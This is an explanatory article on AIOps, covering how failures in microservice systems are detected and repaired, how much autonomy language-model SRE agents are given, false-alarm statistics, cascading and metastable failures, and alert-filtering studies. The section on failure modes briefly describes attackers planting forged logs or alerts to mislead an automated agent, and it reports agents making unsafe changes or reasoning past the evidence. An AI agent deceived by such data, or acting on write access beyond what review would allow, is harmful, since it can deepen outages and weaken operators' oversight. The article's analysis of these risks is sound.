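# AIOps failure management and the case for and against letting it act without human review

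## How failures in computer services are found and repaired automatically

AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) is the use of machine learning, and more recently AI agents, to run computer services, especially to detect, diagnose and repair their failures. An AI agent here is a language model that chooses its own steps and calls software tools to carry them out. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the profession of keeping online services available, and an agent that does this work is an SRE agent. Companies have long let simple programs restart a crashed server or withdraw a bad software release without human approval. They now have to decide how far to allow the same for agents that diagnose a failure and choose the repair themselves.

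### The parts of an online service

A large website consists of many small programs called microservices. Each has a narrow job, such as checking passwords or calculating delivery costs, and runs as several identical copies, or instances, on different machines. Load balancers spread incoming requests across the instances, and databases store the data that must be kept. Tufts DOCC Lab's *Characterizing Microservice Architectures* describes a system near the upper end in size. Its 2023 analysis of Meta, the owner of Facebook, found more than 18,500 services and 12 million running instances. One click can trigger tens or hundreds of operations in services owned by different teams. In *Backstitch*, a paper about work on a short-video platform's microservices, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that no engineer fully knows the services and paths involved.

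A cluster manager keeps the copies running. Kubernetes, which Google released as open-source software in 2014, is a widely used one. An operator specifies a desired state, such as ten copies of version 12 of the checkout service, and Kubernetes changes the actual state until it matches. According to the project's *Overview*, Kubernetes restarts containers (the sealed packages in which the copies run) when they fail, kills those that do not respond to a health check, and sends no traffic to new ones until they are ready. Operators choose their own monitoring and alerting tools.

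AIOps tools work on telemetry, the data that a running service emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, describes three forms. Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that end in an error. Logs are timestamped messages from a service. A trace records the path of a single request through the services that handle it.

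Metrics, logs and traces each give an incomplete picture. Very different failures can produce similar metrics, log messages usually lack context, such as where in the program the call came from, and traces have gaps. On the video platform, Dang and colleagues found in July 2025 that 673 of 1,133 services lost the link between a request and its later work in at least one place. The requests still succeeded, so the ordinary tests passed and nobody noticed that the traces were wrong.

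### From a slow page to a rollback

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service, and a bug makes every order wait for a slow database query. Engineers writing for Google Cloud say that releasing a new build of a program is a frequent cause of outages, and that live traffic surprises even teams that tested carefully.

To detect failures, a rule or a trained detector monitors the telemetry and sends an alert when some condition holds. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this during releases. Each health check combines a metric query, a pass-or-fail rule and the stages of the release in which the rule applies. The rule may be a fixed limit, such as an error rate below 1%. Comparing the machines that already have the new version with a matched group that does not is more useful in practice, because an evening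 rush slows both groups alike and so does not make the check fail. In the shop, orders take two seconds on the updated machines and a third of a second elsewhere, so the check fails and an alert goes out. The shop now has an incident, which is a failure or threatened failure that needs a response.

By this time other alerts are arriving. The shopping-cart service has slowed down because it waits on checkout, the database is under heavy load, and requests are timing out at the load balancer. Grouping software bundles alerts that arrive close together or come from services that call one another, so that the engineer on duty sees one problem instead of forty. If the grouping fails, the engineer may face an alert storm, a burst of alerts too large to read one by one.

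The next step is root cause analysis, the search for the component and the defect that started the failure. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT services, uses almost the same example, a service that becomes slow after a routine release. The agent in that example looks up recent changes and then runs a few queries that can distinguish between rival explanations. In the shop, the traces show that most of the delay comes from one database call, and the change record shows a release ten minutes before the first alert, so the release is the likely cause.

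The service that looks slow may not be the source of the failure. *Beyond Fault Localization*, a 2026 study of agents that diagnose microservice failures, reports a disk fault on a storage machine that showed up as slow responses further downstream. Timing alone would not have identified the cause. The agent focused on a service that was always noisy and never examined the storage machines.

The shop could now give the database more capacity, switch off the new feature, or roll back to the previous version. Any of these would be a mitigation, an action that restores the service whether or not it removes the underlying defect. A repair removes the defect, which here means correcting the query. Rollback appeals to people under time pressure because they can undo a change before they understand what was wrong with it, but it helps only when a change caused the problem. *An Empirical Study of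 Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) lists rollback as the mitigation in 15.2% of incidents (8.9% code rollbacks and 6.3% configuration rollbacks).

Kubernetes can carry out the rollback with one command. It replaces the copies a few at a time and by default keeps at least three quarters of them running. But Kubernetes' manual page *Deployments* warns that a rollback restores only the template from which Kubernetes makes the copies, which specifies the program version and its settings. Anything the new version wrote to the database stays there. If the release also rearranged the database tables, the old program might be unable to read the data.

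According to the manual, Kubernetes only reports a stalled release and leaves any rollback to other programs. The shop's release would not stall, because the new copies start up and answer requests, though slowly. Detecting that they are slow enough to require action takes a separate check. Meta uses health checks for this. Most production pipelines there roll back automatically after a failed check, while some pause and call an engineer.

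Finally, a person or program has to check that the repair worked. Kubernetes can confirm that copies of the old version are running, but customers may still be unable to pay. To find out, the shop has to check the metric that raised the alert and see whether orders return to a third of a second and stay there. If they do not, either the diagnosis was wrong or the release did damage that remained after it was removed, and the search starts again.

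### The term AIOps and the arrival of language models

The research firm Gartner coined the term AIOps in 2016. At first it stood for algorithmic IT operations, and Gartner (2017) still explained it that way in an interview with its analyst Pankaj Prasad. The products he described gathered data from many monitoring tools, processed the stream of events and might connect to automation tools. Prasad already spoke in that interview of analytics that would not only recommend the best action but also trigger it automatically. "Artificial intelligence" later replaced "algorithmic", a change DevClass joked about in *AIOps they did it again, played with your heart, new acronym shame*.

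For years, AIOps fell well short of finding and repairing failures automatically. A survey by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) of 183 papers from January 2020 to December 2024 explains why. Engineers had to convert raw logs and traces by hand into features that a model could use. A model tuned to one software system performed much worse on another, or on the same system after a minor change. Each model did one job, so finding the faulty component and identifying the type of fault required two models. Work on remediation was mostly limited to sending the incident to the right team or suggesting a solution.

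Language models eased several of these limits at once. They read logs as text, often without prior feature extraction, and they can use material written for people, such as design documents, source code and past incident reports. RCAgent, one of the systems in the survey, uses logs to find a suspicious component, then fetches the matching code and has a language model analyse it. A model can also skip the older intermediate steps and write a root cause report directly, with its reasoning spelled out. This is convenient for the engineer who reads the report, but it creates a new hazard that Bilal and colleagues call narrative drift, in which an explanation is coherent but only loosely connected to the system under investigation.

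Language models can also write scripts and call tools, which matters more for the question of human approval because the same system that explains a failure can then act on it.

### Five degrees of automated remediation

Zhang and colleagues sort the use of language models in remediation into five degrees, which they drew from the literature and refined in interviews with on-call engineers.

| Degree | What the language model does | What is left for a person |
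|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Answers questions from staff about the system | Diagnosis, decision and action |
| Proposing a solution | Suggests a mitigation, often on the basis of past incidents | Judging the proposal and putting it into practice |
| Recommending commands | Picks an existing script or the next command to type | Running it, or declining to |
| Writing scripts | Writes a new script for this particular failure | Reading the script and running it |
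| Executing scripts | Writes the script and runs it on the live system | Nothing, unless the operator adds an approval step |

Human approval can be skipped only in the last row. In the earlier rows, the model doesn't need write access (permission to change a live system rather than only read from it), and a person has to act before anything changes. Once the model has write access, whether approval is required depends on how the operator sets up the system. Under full human review, a person approves every change before it takes effect, and an operator can require this even of an agent that is technically able to act alone. Changes can also, in effect, go unreviewed when the model lacks write access, since an engineer who runs a generated script without reading it has approved it in name only.

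There is little research on the last degree, automatic execution. Zhang and colleagues cite five works on it and write that its practical effectiveness remains to be verified. Their literature ends in 2024, but Bilal and colleagues, who searched up to the end of August 2026 and rank systems by their authority, also found little work on systems that act. Of 13 systems tested on operational tasks, eight could only read. The other five could propose changes or carry out limited ones, and four of them did carry some out, mostly in controlled environments. No study followed a system through the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Some companies run agents that they describe only in engineering reports or not at all, so the published record probably understates what is in use.

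Automated systems made repairs without human approval before language models existed, as with restarts in Kubernetes and rollbacks at Meta. In those cases, engineers set the trigger and a narrow response in advance. Meta's system withdraws only the change being deployed at the time. By contrast, an agent that writes its own scripts can do anything its permissions allow, including things nobody foresaw when granting them.

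### How such systems go wrong

The same error does more harm when a system has more authority to act. Bilal and colleagues expect read-only assistants to do harm mainly by wasting time and giving misleading explanations, and agents with write access to do it mainly by making unsafe changes and rolling them back late. Seven kinds of failure matter most when deciding how much authority to give a system.

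- False alarm: an alert with no failure behind it that calls for action. Where rollback is automatic, a false alarm withdraws a good release, and Meta spent a year bringing the false-positive rate of its health checks down from 12.1% to 2.7%.
- Missed failure: a real failure that no rule or detector picks up, for instance because someone loosened a threshold to stop the false alarms.
- Wrong diagnosis: the system blames the wrong component or the wrong defect. *Beyond Fault Localization* found agents that never gathered the decisive evidence, misread it, or overrode it with reasoning that had no basis in the data.
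- Ineffective repair: an action that leaves the failure in place and uses up time, such as restarting the checkout service when the database is at fault.
- Harmful repair: an action that makes matters worse, like a rollback to a version that cannot read the current data.
- Cascade of automatic actions: one automatic reaction overloads or disables other parts, and their own automation reacts in turn. Engineers call a failure that spreads this way a cascading failure, and they call an overload metastable if it sustains itself after the event that triggered it has passed.
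- Deception by forged data: an attacker plants false log lines, metrics or alerts so that the system misjudges what is happening. Outsiders do not always need to break in for this, because some services copy text that users typed into their logs.

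## Why false alarms dominate and automatic repairs can spread a failure

An automatic repair usually starts with an alarm, and a detector that looks accurate can still send mostly false ones. How many depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of checks at which a fault is really present. The detection rate is the share of those checks that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy checks that raise one anyway. Bayes' theorem combines them into precision, the share of alarms that are real:

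precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a company checks 10,000 signals every minute, which makes 14.4 million checks a day, and a real fault is present in 100 of those checks. The detector catches 90% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the healthy checks. It sends 90 true alarms and about 14,400 false ones, so about 0.6% of its alarms are real. A program that restarted a server at every alarm would make 160 needless restarts for each useful one.

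Catching more of the real faults hardly helps. Misfiring less often does.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 14,400 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 14,400 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 1,440 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 90 | 144 | 38% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every trace, only two thirds of its alarms would be real if it misfired on one harmless record in 100,000. If it misfired on one in 1,000, the real share would drop to about 2%. He expected the problem to grow because faster computers write more log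 records, while break-ins do not increase as quickly.

Because faults are rare, overall accuracy also makes a detector look better than it is. In the company above, a detector that never sent an alarm would be right in 99.9993% of checks.

### Grouping alerts and waiting for them to persist

Real faults tend to last longer than one check and to disturb several signals, which the calculation above leaves out. If each of the 100 faults disturbs five signals for ten minutes, 5,000 checks are faulty, the detector sends 4,500 true alarms, and 24% of all alarms are real. Grouping the alarms by service turns the 4,500 into about 100 incidents. But if the false alarms fall at random across the services, most of them remain ungrouped, and the share of notices with a fault behind them drops below 1% again. Ignoring groups of one removes these false alarms, but it also misses any fault visible in only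 one signal. Pooling the measurements of several small services can hide faults too. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its handbook for reliability engineers, warns that the complete failure of one service may then not count as significant.

Another common remedy is to raise an alarm only after the detector flags a problem at three checks in a row. If misfires are independent, the false-positive rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, and the company would see a false alarm about every ten weeks. But a fault that lasts exactly three minutes now has a 73% chance of detection (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and every alarm comes two minutes later.

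The misfires are probably not independent, though. An evening rush that makes a signal look wrong at 8:00 will probably make it look wrong at 8:01 too. If each misfire has a 50% chance of repeating at the next check, misfires still satisfy the three-in-a-row rule at about 3,600 checks a day.

The longer an alarm waits, the more requests fail before an engineer hears of it. Google gives the example of a service that aims for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days. If the alarm requires an hour of excess errors, a total outage sets it off only after that hour, when failures have already reached 140% of what the target permits for the full 30 days. With a ten-minute wait, a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never sets off the alarm. Google recommends a rule that takes severity into account. One version pages an engineer when the error rate over both the past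 hour and the past five minutes is at least 14.4 times what the target permits. A total outage meets this condition in under a minute if traffic is steady, while a mild problem has to last much longer.

No choice of rule escapes the trade-off entirely. Factory engineers met it long before cloud operators did: Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculate how much delay comes with the timers that plants use to suppress nuisance alarms. The general theory, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) surveys, treats alarm-raising as a choice of threshold. A higher threshold brings fewer false alarms and a longer delay. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the size of the delay for an optimal procedure that adds up the evidence from check to check:

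delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ D

D measures how different the telemetry looks after the fault from how it looked before. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer always adds a delay of 2.3 ÷ D checks. At one check a minute, that is about five minutes for an obvious fault with D = 0.5 and almost four hours for a faint one with D = 0.01. The formula also assumes that the operator knows in advance what telemetry the fault will produce, which is rarely true for a new kind of failure.

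*Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measures the same trade-off in simulations. The monitor tracked 20 connections in a network over 151 overlapping periods. Even with a strict threshold for each test, it raised a false alarm in 90% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A higher threshold and a longer required run of positive tests cut this to 10%, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest setting had missed none.

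### From a false alarm to an outage

A false alarm can wake an engineer for nothing, but if it triggers a repair, it can also reduce capacity. Suppose ten servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second, share a load of 800, so each handles 80. If a faulty health check marks three healthy servers as down, the load balancer stops using them. The remaining seven then get about 114 requests a second each, which is more than they can handle.

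Requests pile up on the seven servers and responses slow down until another server fails its health check. Each remaining server gets 133 requests a second when six are left, and 160 when five are left. The first alarm was false, but removing that server caused a real overload, so the later alarms are true. An engineer or agent who arrives by then finds plenty of evidence for a real failure and little trace of the mistake that started it. Health checks removed working capacity in much the same way during the Amazon outage of October 2025.

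The number of servers a program can safely remove depends on the current load. It can remove two at 800 requests a second and seven at 300. So a repair can be harmful even when each server's diagnosis is correct.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes the same spread between whole clusters of servers and says it may take only a couple of minutes, because load balancers and schedulers react so fast. Restarts can prolong the failure. If half the copies of a program are still starting up and the other half are about to be killed for failing their health checks, none of them does any work, and temporarily turning off the checks may let the service stabilize. To recover, the service then needs a much lower load than the one at which it began to crash. In Google's example, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will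 almost certainly not stop the crashes. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at any moment, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

Operators can build in guards. According to *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the load balancer sends traffic to every server if all of them fail their checks, on the reasoning that a slow server is better than none. That rule does not help at the start of the ten-server example, where seven servers still pass. AWS's *Failure Management* also suggests longer intervals and timeouts for health checks. These keep overloaded servers in use, with slower responses, but also delay the removal of dead ones.

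### How retries multiply

Programs commonly retry failed requests. This works well and adds almost no load when failures are brief and rare, but if overload is causing the failures, retries add more load to a system that already has too much.

Retries multiply when several layers of services each retry. Suppose a web page calls the checkout service, checkout calls a pricing service, and pricing calls a database, and each of the three callers tries up to three times. If the database keeps failing, pricing calls it three times for each of checkout's three tries, and checkout repeats all of this for each of the web page's three tries. One click can therefore cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the database. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calculates that five layers with three tries each would multiply the database's load by 243, and says the database would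 then be unlikely ever to recover.

These are maximum figures. If 1% of database calls fail at random, nearly every request succeeds on the first or second try, and retries raise the load by about 1%. The danger is that a system can move quickly from one condition to the other, and monitoring under normal load gives little warning.

The usual remedies are to retry at only one layer, wait longer after each failure, add a random delay so that callers do not all retry at once, and limit each program's retries. An agent that repeats a failed repair command, or restarts a service until it responds, adds another layer of retries, and its attempts multiply those of the other layers unless it shares a limit with them.

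### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes retry storms and several similar breakdowns as one kind of failure. A system is in a stable state when its load is low enough that it recovers from any temporary overload. In a vulnerable state it runs normally, but a large enough disturbance, the trigger, can cause a lasting overload. The overload lasts because of a sustaining effect, a reaction to overload that produces more overload. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known such loops. Their experience with these loops is a reason to trust the theory more.

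Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, turned the description into theorems. The load below which a system is always safe is

stable limit = normal capacity ÷ (greatest amplification of load × greatest reduction of capacity)

where the last two are factors of 1 or more. The ten servers have a normal capacity of 1,000 requests a second. If clients try up to three times and nothing reduces capacity except the trigger, the stable limit is 333. At 800 the service is vulnerable, even though one fifth of its capacity is free. With unlimited retries there is no safe load at all. To be stable at 800 the company would need 24 servers instead of ten, and this explains why, as Huang and colleagues point out, operators choose to run in the vulnerable state all the time.

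If someone then notices that the three removed servers were healthy and puts them back, the trigger is gone and capacity returns to 1,000. But if customers' programs are by then sending each request twice on average, the load is 1,600. Most requests time out and the programs send them again, so the service stays down even though all ten servers are healthy and the number of customers is normal.

Caches, which keep copies of frequently used data, can produce the same result without any retries. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second behind a cache that handles 90% of requests, so together they serve 3,000. If the cache restarts empty, up to 3,000 requests a second reach the database and time out. Because they time out, no answers come back to refill the cache, and the failure continues even though the cache is running again.

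At the last step of the online shop's repair, then, the release may have been the cause even if rolling it back does not restore the service. An agent that concludes otherwise will look for a second fault that does not exist. Ending the failure requires breaking the loop, usually by turning customers away until the load is low enough or by stopping the retries. Both look drastic, and an operator would have good reason to reserve them for a person. However, another theorem in the same paper gives a reason to act quickly. Amplification grows for as long as the trigger lasts, and if it stays below the ratio of normal capacity to normal load (1.25 for the ten servers), the system recovers by itself once someone removes the trigger. A ten-minute wait for approval can therefore let the failure grow until a rollback can no longer end it.

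Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that this theory describes the symptoms of overload but not their cause. They simulated a server that handles 35 requests per time step, under a normal load of 30, with clients that retry every four steps. After a small surge, the backlog cleared. After a larger one, it grew without limit even though the load had returned to 30, because the server was spending its time on retries of requests it had already answered. The standard response is to reject requests, but in this model the server only needs to put new requests ahead of retries.

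In their account, the underlying fault lies in how components are combined. Each component reacts to a disturbance in a way that would steady it if it were alone but that disturbs the others. The resulting loop need not involve overload. On a large commercial gaming platform, a cluster management program got into a state where the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Huang and colleagues' formula would not have predicted this, since it includes only load and capacity. The broader account is more worrying for automatic repair, because a load balancer, a restart program and an SRE agent could each pass every test alone and still form such a loop together.

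### Small error rates over many actions

Even without a loop, a low rate of harmful repairs adds up. If a change makes matters worse with probability p, and the changes are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change among n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent makes 50 changes a day and one in 1,000 does harm, the chance of at least one harmful change in a month of 1,500 changes is 78%. To keep that chance below 10% over a year, no more than about one in 173,000 changes could do harm.

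Tests of ordinary size cannot establish rates that low. Ruling out a harm rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trials without any harm. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers 90 test problems for SRE agents, a large set for the field, including a metastable failure. An agent that got through all 90 without doing harm might still do harm in 3% of cases.

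The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors are unlikely to be, because the same model with the same instructions will tend to misread the same pattern in the same way each time. Correlated errors leave the expected number of harmful changes at 1.5 a month but concentrate them in fewer months. In the extreme case where all the changes in a month succeed or fail together, the chance of any harm that month drops from 78% to 0.1%, but if harm occurs, all 1,500 changes are harmful. Online services are poorly protected against such errors, because running ten copies of a program helps only if the copies fail separately.

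A human reviewer who blocks nine in ten harmful changes lowers the monthly chance of harm from 78% to 14%, as long as the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. That condition is hard to meet when the reviewer relies mainly on the agent's own explanation.

### What these calculations leave open

The numbers for the imaginary company are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. With 10,000 faulty checks a day instead of 100, the detector whose alerts were right 0.6% of the time would be right 38% of the time. The real values can only come from counting alerts and faults in running clouds.

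Metastable failures are even harder to count. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21, though some are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. They also attribute at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud division over a decade to such failures. But companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and an overload that clears up after two minutes leaves no public record, so the sample can't be used to estimate the odds that a given overload or automatic repair will end in a metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare cause of failures overall but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported outages.

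*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict the conditions under which a given service becomes vulnerable, since there are far too many combinations of settings and loads to test them all. Operators need the service's own records to estimate how often a trigger arrives under those conditions.

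## False alarms measured in large cloud services

An operator can find out how many of its alerts matter by comparing them with its incident records. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) did this in *AlertGuardian*, using nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems and the about 200,000 rules behind them. They don't name the company, but it is almost certainly Tencent, the Chinese internet company where four of them work. More than 70% of the systems each averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. Some systems sent tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failures.

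The researchers also counted incidents for four of the systems, which run games, office software, media and education services. Together, these four sent 10.7 million alerts and had 618 incidents in the nine days, or about 17,000 alerts per incident. The extra alerts were not all false, because one failure can set off alerts in every service that depends on the broken one, but no team can read 17,000 alerts to find one incident.

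### Where the noise comes from

Much of the noise at Tencent came from persistent and periodic alerts. Persistent alerts stay on whether or not anything is wrong, usually because someone set a threshold too low. For example, a rule that fires when a processor is more than 40% busy may fire all day on a healthy server with plenty of work. Periodic alerts return on a schedule. One machine restarted every night as planned, and each restart set off a burst of alerts. The machine was down each time, but these were still false alarms because nobody needed to do anything.

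The company also had too many alert rules, with 59,607 active in one system. Engineers wrote overlapping rules for the same fault, so one stopped program could trigger two different alerts. As traffic changes, a fixed threshold that once made sense starts triggering false alarms, but rules stayed in force indefinitely because the engineers who could correct them were busy with live incidents.

Huawei's cloud division had similar problems several years earlier. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, analysed more than 4 million alerts from two years and surveyed 18 on-call engineers. They describe six bad patterns:

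- names that explain nothing, such as "Instance x is abnormal"
- misleading severity levels
- outdated or unsuitable rules
- alerts that switch on and off as a metric hovers around its threshold
- alerts that repeat for hours
- cascades, in which one failure sets off alerts in many services

During one five-hour storm of alerts, Huawei's engineers received 2,751. About 30% were the same lowest-severity warning about the number of processes in a load-balancing program. Cascades are a different problem because their alerts are true. In one of Huawei's examples, a storage service reported a full disk, and two minutes later a database that used the storage reported that it could not save changes. An engineer needs the first alert much more than the second.

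Eleven Huawei services produced 4 million alerts in two years, or about 5,500 a day, while a single typical Tencent system sent 50 times as many a day. The two companies probably count different things as alerts, so it is hard to compare totals or claims that a tool removed some percentage of alerts.

Huawei's engineers wrote rules to block repeating and flickering alerts. They had to revise these blocking rules whenever a service or an alert rule changed, and they had no clear test for when a blocking rule was outdated. They judged by intuition whether their countermeasures worked.

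### Filtering, summarizing and rewriting rules

Yu and colleagues automated this work in three steps. The first is a filter that compares each alert with an artificial one that fires every minute. A real alert with a badly chosen threshold also fires nearly every minute, so it appears with the artificial alert much more often than an alert about a short failure does. A small model learns how similar each alert is to the artificial one from which alerts appear together and which attributes they share. The filter hides alerts with a similarity of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

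The researchers used the small model because a language model would have been too slow and expensive for so many alerts. The small model processes a minute's worth in less than 200 milliseconds. It also ignores details such as the ID of each copy of a program, so it groups the same alert from a thousand copies as one kind of alert.

After training on six days of data, the filter hid 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts over the following three days, depending on the system, with a headline figure of 94.8%. A much simpler method, which shows only high-severity alerts, hid 84% to 85%. The filter left engineers with about a third as many alerts to read as the simpler method did.

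In the second step, a language model reads the remaining alerts, looks up related documents and past incident tickets, and decides whether anyone needs to act. If so, it writes a short report with the probable cause and a proposed solution. If not, it sends nothing. On the gaming system, its decisions on whether action was needed matched the incident reports in 98.5% of cases, and it named the right cause in 90.5%. Without the company's documents, the figures fell to 86.5% and 82.5%. The 98.5% is hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues do not give the share of cases that called for action. If few did, a model could reach a high score while missing many of them.

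In the third step, a group of language-model agents looks every half hour for rules that produce noise and drafts better versions. One agent replays each draft against past alerts. It sends the draft back if the new rule would have missed any critical alert, or if more than 5% of its alerts would still have been noise. Engineers make the final decision on drafts that pass.

| Type of change | Proposed | Accepted | Share accepted |
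|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a duplicate rule | 194 | 158 | 81% |
| Merging similar rules | 385 | 111 | 29% |
| Changing a threshold | 310 | 76 | 25% |
| Adding a time condition, such as silence during maintenance | 285 | 30 | 11% |
| All | 1,174 | 375 | 32% |

Engineers saw only proposals that had passed the automatic replay, and they still rejected two thirds. Without their review, all 1,174 changes would have taken effect. A rejection doesn't prove that a change was harmful, since engineers may have been cautious or short of time, and nobody tested the rejected rules. But the pattern of rejections fits the risks of the changes. A duplicate rule is easy to recognize and safe to remove, while a time condition can suppress the alert for a real failure because of when it happens. Yu and colleagues say such conditions are prone to error when workloads vary, and nine days of past alerts contain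 few examples of such failures.

### What a filter can hide

A filter that hides 95% of alerts is useful only if the other 5% include the important ones. Yu and colleagues measure this with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision, here the share of displayed alerts that are critical, with recall, the share of critical alerts that the filter displays. (Recall is the same quantity as the detection rate.) The formula is

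F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the gaming system, the filter cut daily alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000, with an F1 of 0.92. This score is possible with any recall from 85% to 100%. If precision and recall are both 92%, engineers see 13,800 critical alerts a day and the filter hides another 1,200.

Most of these 1,200 misses may do no harm. The gaming system had about 15 incidents a day, which would mean about a thousand critical alerts per incident, and a few visible alerts are enough to reveal a failure. But the misses are unlikely to be spread evenly. The filter treats similar alerts alike, so it will tend to hide either most of the alerts about a given failure or hardly any. It is most likely to hide failures whose alerts look like noise, such as a slow memory leak that keeps one alert on for days or a backup that fails at the same time every night.

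The score would probably not reflect such a miss, because Yu and colleagues identified critical alerts from incident reports written by the engineers whose work the tool is meant to ease. If nobody noticed a failure, there was no report of it, and the filter could hide every alert from that failure without lowering its score.

The most impressive result has the same problem. After the company introduced all three steps on the gaming system, the average time to recover from an incident fell from 156 minutes to 21. Engineers may well work faster when they receive ten alerts a minute instead of 200. But the tool's developers compared the system only with its own past, not with a similar system that lacked the tool, and they counted only incidents that someone found.

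Security teams have thought harder about the harm a miss can do. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a false alert that gets through takes some of an analyst's time, while an attack whose alert is hidden can do unlimited damage. Designers therefore set a limit on misses first, typically below 2% of malicious alerts, and then hide as many alerts as they can within it. F1, by contrast, gives precision and recall equal weight. If the Tencent filter's recall is 92%, it misses 8% of what it should catch, which is four times the 2% limit.

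Even a filter that misses little at first can get worse as people add exceptions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that security software uses to detect attacks, reports that exclusions for false alarms accumulate and persist. The number of alerts helps explain why people add them. One security center cited in the study received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were successful attacks, between two and 13 a day, while 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. Excluding such activity solves a real problem, but if the exclusion remains after that reason no longer applies, it also hides whatever matches it later.

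If an agent makes repairs from a filtered stream of alerts, a hidden alert can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. In Huawei's storage example, suppose the disk alert had repeated for weeks and the filter had started removing it as noise. The agent would then receive only the information that the database could not save changes, and might restart it.

### Releases and scaling that look like faults

Some false alarms come from changes that operators make on purpose. *CAPMix* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with large computing clusters for AI. Metrics there jump when operators try a new release on a few machines first (a canary release), when software adds or removes capacity as demand changes, and when log rotation, the routine replacement of full log files, causes a burst of disk activity. Real faults are also common, with 19.3% of tasks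 failing in one of the company's production environments.

A detector that learns only from normal history tends to flag all of these jumps. An alternative is to train it on artificial faults, but some of these look almost normal and others are more extreme than anything in production. Mou and colleagues' detector, CAPMix, is designed to correct for both problems. It makes an artificial fault by copying a piece of one metric's history into another stretch and sometimes adding a trend. If the result still looks nearly normal, CAPMix labels it only partly anomalous. It also blends artificial faults with normal data to make the extreme ones more realistic.

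In a test on data from Kuaishou's clusters, a scheduled log rotation made an older detector's anomaly score fluctuate sharply, while CAPMix's score stayed fairly stable. Over the whole test, CAPMix had a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.79. The researchers had injected faults into the machines, and 37% of the measurements were anomalous. Where real faults are much rarer, CAPMix's precision would be much lower, for the base-rate reasons explained earlier. Mou and colleagues write that CAPMix reduced false alarms in production, but they support this with selected cases rather than counts of false alarms before and after its introduction.

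Results also varied widely between data sets. On public collections of server and cloud metrics, CAPMix's F1 ranged from 0.27 to 0.80, and an older detector scored 0.61 on the collection where CAPMix scored 0.27. A company can't infer from a good average that a detector will work on its own services. Some newer tests specifically measure false alarms of this kind. For example, *Towards Generalizable Context-aware Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents a cloud benchmark with 29 fault scenarios and a set of normal situations chosen because they look like faults.

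An agent's own restarts, rollbacks and scaling disturb the metrics in the same way, so the agent could mistake the effects of its repair for a new fault.

### How published detector scores mislead

Research papers often report F1 scores of 0.9 or more for detectors, and for years many of them used a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one minute of a fault, the rule counts every minute of that fault as detected. It leaves false alarms outside the fault unchanged. Xu, Chen and colleagues introduced the rule in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (2018). Their reason was sensible, since an operator facing an hour-long fault needs one prompt alert and does not care whether the detector flags all 60 minutes.

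Suppose a service has one two-hour fault in a day, and a detector raises alarms at random in one minute out of 40. On average it flags three of the 120 faulty minutes and 33 of the 1,320 healthy ones.

| | Minute by minute | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty minutes counted as detected | 3 | 120 |
| Healthy minutes flagged | 33 | 33 |
| Precision | 8% | 78% |
| Recall | 2.5% | 100% |
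| F1 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

The random detector has a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once, and one hit is enough for the high score.

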